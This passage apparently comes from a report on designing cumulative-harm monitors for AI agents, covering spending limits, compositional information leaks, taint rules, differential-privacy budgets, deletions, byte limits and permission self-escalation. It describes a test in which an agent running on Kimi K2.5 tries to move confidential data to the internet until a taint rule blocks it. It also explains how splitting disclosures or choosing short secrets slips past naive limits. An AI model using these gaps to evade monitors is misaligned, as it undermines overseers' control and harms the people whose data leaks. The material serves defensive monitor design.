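The premise that total harm is no more than the sum of the charges fits money best, since losing $90 three times costs $270. Even here, the charge measures only the money spent, so the limit bounds the agent's spending but not the consequences of what it buys. If an agent pays a $100 bribe, the company's fines and legal costs could be thousands of times larger.

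Information is much harder to limit cumulatively. Suppose a department has ten employees with an average salary of $60,000, and an agent discloses that average. It later discloses that the average for everyone except Maria is $58,000. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that Maria earns $78,000, because the ten salaries total $600,000 and the nine without hers total $522,000. If the monitor counts only the harm each disclosure does alone, it records zero for both, and no cumulative limit will stop this compositional policy violation.

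Counting the harm each action would do alone toward the limit is safe if harm is subadditive, meaning that two sets of actions together never do more harm than the sum of what each would do separately. Money satisfies this condition, but the two averages do not.

One reply is to count each action as more than the harm it does alone. If revealing Maria's salary does harm *H*, the monitor could count each average as *H*/2 and set the limit below *H*. The agent could then disclose one average but not both. This restores the guarantee but blocks a lot of harmless work. If a company has 50 files, and any two of them might be harmful together, the agent could share only one.

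A better reply is to let the charge depend on history. Let *f* be the harm done by everything so far, starting at zero, and charge each action the amount by which it would increase *f*. The sum of the charges then equals the total harm exactly, because every intermediate value cancels:

(*f*₁ − 0) + (*f*₂ − *f*₁) + … + (*f*ₙ − *f*ₙ₋₁) = *f*ₙ

With this method, the first average adds nothing to the cumulative total and the second adds *H*, so the monitor allows the first and refuses the second. It would allow either average on its own, which is what the company wants. In principle, the method works for any harm that a monitor can calculate from the record.

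It is hard to calculate because somebody has to anticipate that the two averages combine, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. A company with 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs of them, and many more groups of three. The recipient may also have information that the monitor lacks. A colleague who has already seen the department's average needs only one disclosure to work out Maria's salary, and nothing in the agent's record would show this.

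Schneider argued, for a more basic reason, that monitors cannot exactly enforce a ban on information leaks. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different, and a monitor sees only the run that took place. He proposed enforcing a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. For example, a monitor can stop a program from sending any message after it has read a file.

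*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* tested a rule of this kind. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 had to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. It succeeded in reading the data in the sixth of 12 rounds. The system then marked the session as tainted and blocked every later attempt to reach the internet, until the agent stopped trying. The rule also severely restricts ordinary work, because a session that has read one confidential file can't look up a train time online afterwards.

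### A proven bound on many small disclosures

Differential privacy is a rare case in which researchers have proved a useful bound on the combined effect of many small disclosures. It applies to statistics about groups of people. A system adds random noise to each answer so that the answer depends very little on any one person's data.

A procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of possible answers, the probability of an answer in that set is at most *e*^*ε* times as high with one database as with the other. At *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. If an insurer has a 1% chance of refusing Maria cover when her data is left out, including her data in one query at *ε* = 0.1 can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

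The guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows, unlike the protection from a list of dangerous pairs. When a system gives two private answers, their factors multiply, so their values of *ε* add. The system can therefore add up the *ε* of each query and refuse queries once the total reaches a limit, usually called a privacy budget. This is a cumulative limit with a provably sound way of counting each query.

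For 100 queries at *ε* = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10. A later result, the advanced composition theorem, gives a smaller total in exchange for a small probability *δ*′ that the bound fails. For *k* queries the total is:

*ε* × √(2*k* × ln(1/*δ*′)) + *k* × *ε* × (*e*^*ε* − 1)

With *k* = 100 and *δ*′ = 10⁻⁶, the first part is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. The total is reduced because the random errors in different answers tend to offset each other, so the worst case for all 100 at once is extremely unlikely.

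| Queries at *ε* = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition (*δ*′ = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Simple addition gives the better bound for fewer than 35 queries. It also holds when an agent chooses each query's *ε* after seeing earlier answers, whereas the advanced formula assumes those values are fixed in advance.

A proven bound can still be too loose to protect anyone. If the total *ε* is 6.3, the chance that the insurer refuses Maria could rise from 1% to almost 100% without breaking the guarantee, because *e*^6.3 is more than 500. With a total of 1, that chance could rise to at most about 2.7%. This is real protection, but it allows only ten queries at *ε* = 0.1.

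The noise also rules out many uses. A standard method for counting people at *ε* = 0.1 adds an average error of 10. This hardly matters in a count of 10,000 customers, but it makes a count of ten colleagues useless. An agent emailing a contract can't add noise to it. Differential privacy therefore suits an agent that answers statistical questions about a large database, but most of what an office agent sends is documents and messages.

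### Deletions, data and permissions

The harm from deleting records depends on whether copies remain, so a limit on the number of deletions doesn't reliably limit the harm. If an agent deletes a customer file and later its only backup, each deletion would have been harmless without the other. A charge that depends on history works well here, because a storage system can look up how many copies remain. The charge would be zero for deleting one of two copies and the full value of the file for deleting the last. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the charge can be low even for the last copy, because someone can restore it.

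A cumulative limit on data sent out of a company is naturally measured in bytes, which limits volume reliably but is a poor way to limit harm. At one megabyte a day, copying a 500-gigabyte database would take about 1,370 years, but a single day's megabyte could hold 62,500 passwords of 16 characters. Byte limits therefore work for secrets whose value lies in their bulk, such as a film or a large customer database. Short secrets need a rule that keeps the agent from reading them at all.

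A simple count works worst for permissions. An employee who can only add suppliers or only approve payments can do little harm, but one who can do both can invent a supplier and pay it. A permission also does no harm until somebody uses it, and what it allows may grow as the company connects more systems. The company could count each permission as the most harm it makes possible, but for an administrator's password that might be the loss of everything the company owns.

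Setting the limit at zero is simpler. An agent can then never grant itself a permission, and a person must approve every new one. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* sets this limit with its rule against self-escalation. A monitor can enforce it as easily as a spending limit, because the breach is visible at the first attempt, and nobody has to work out how much each permission counts toward the limit. But whoever approves a new permission has to check what it allows in combination with the ones the agent already has.
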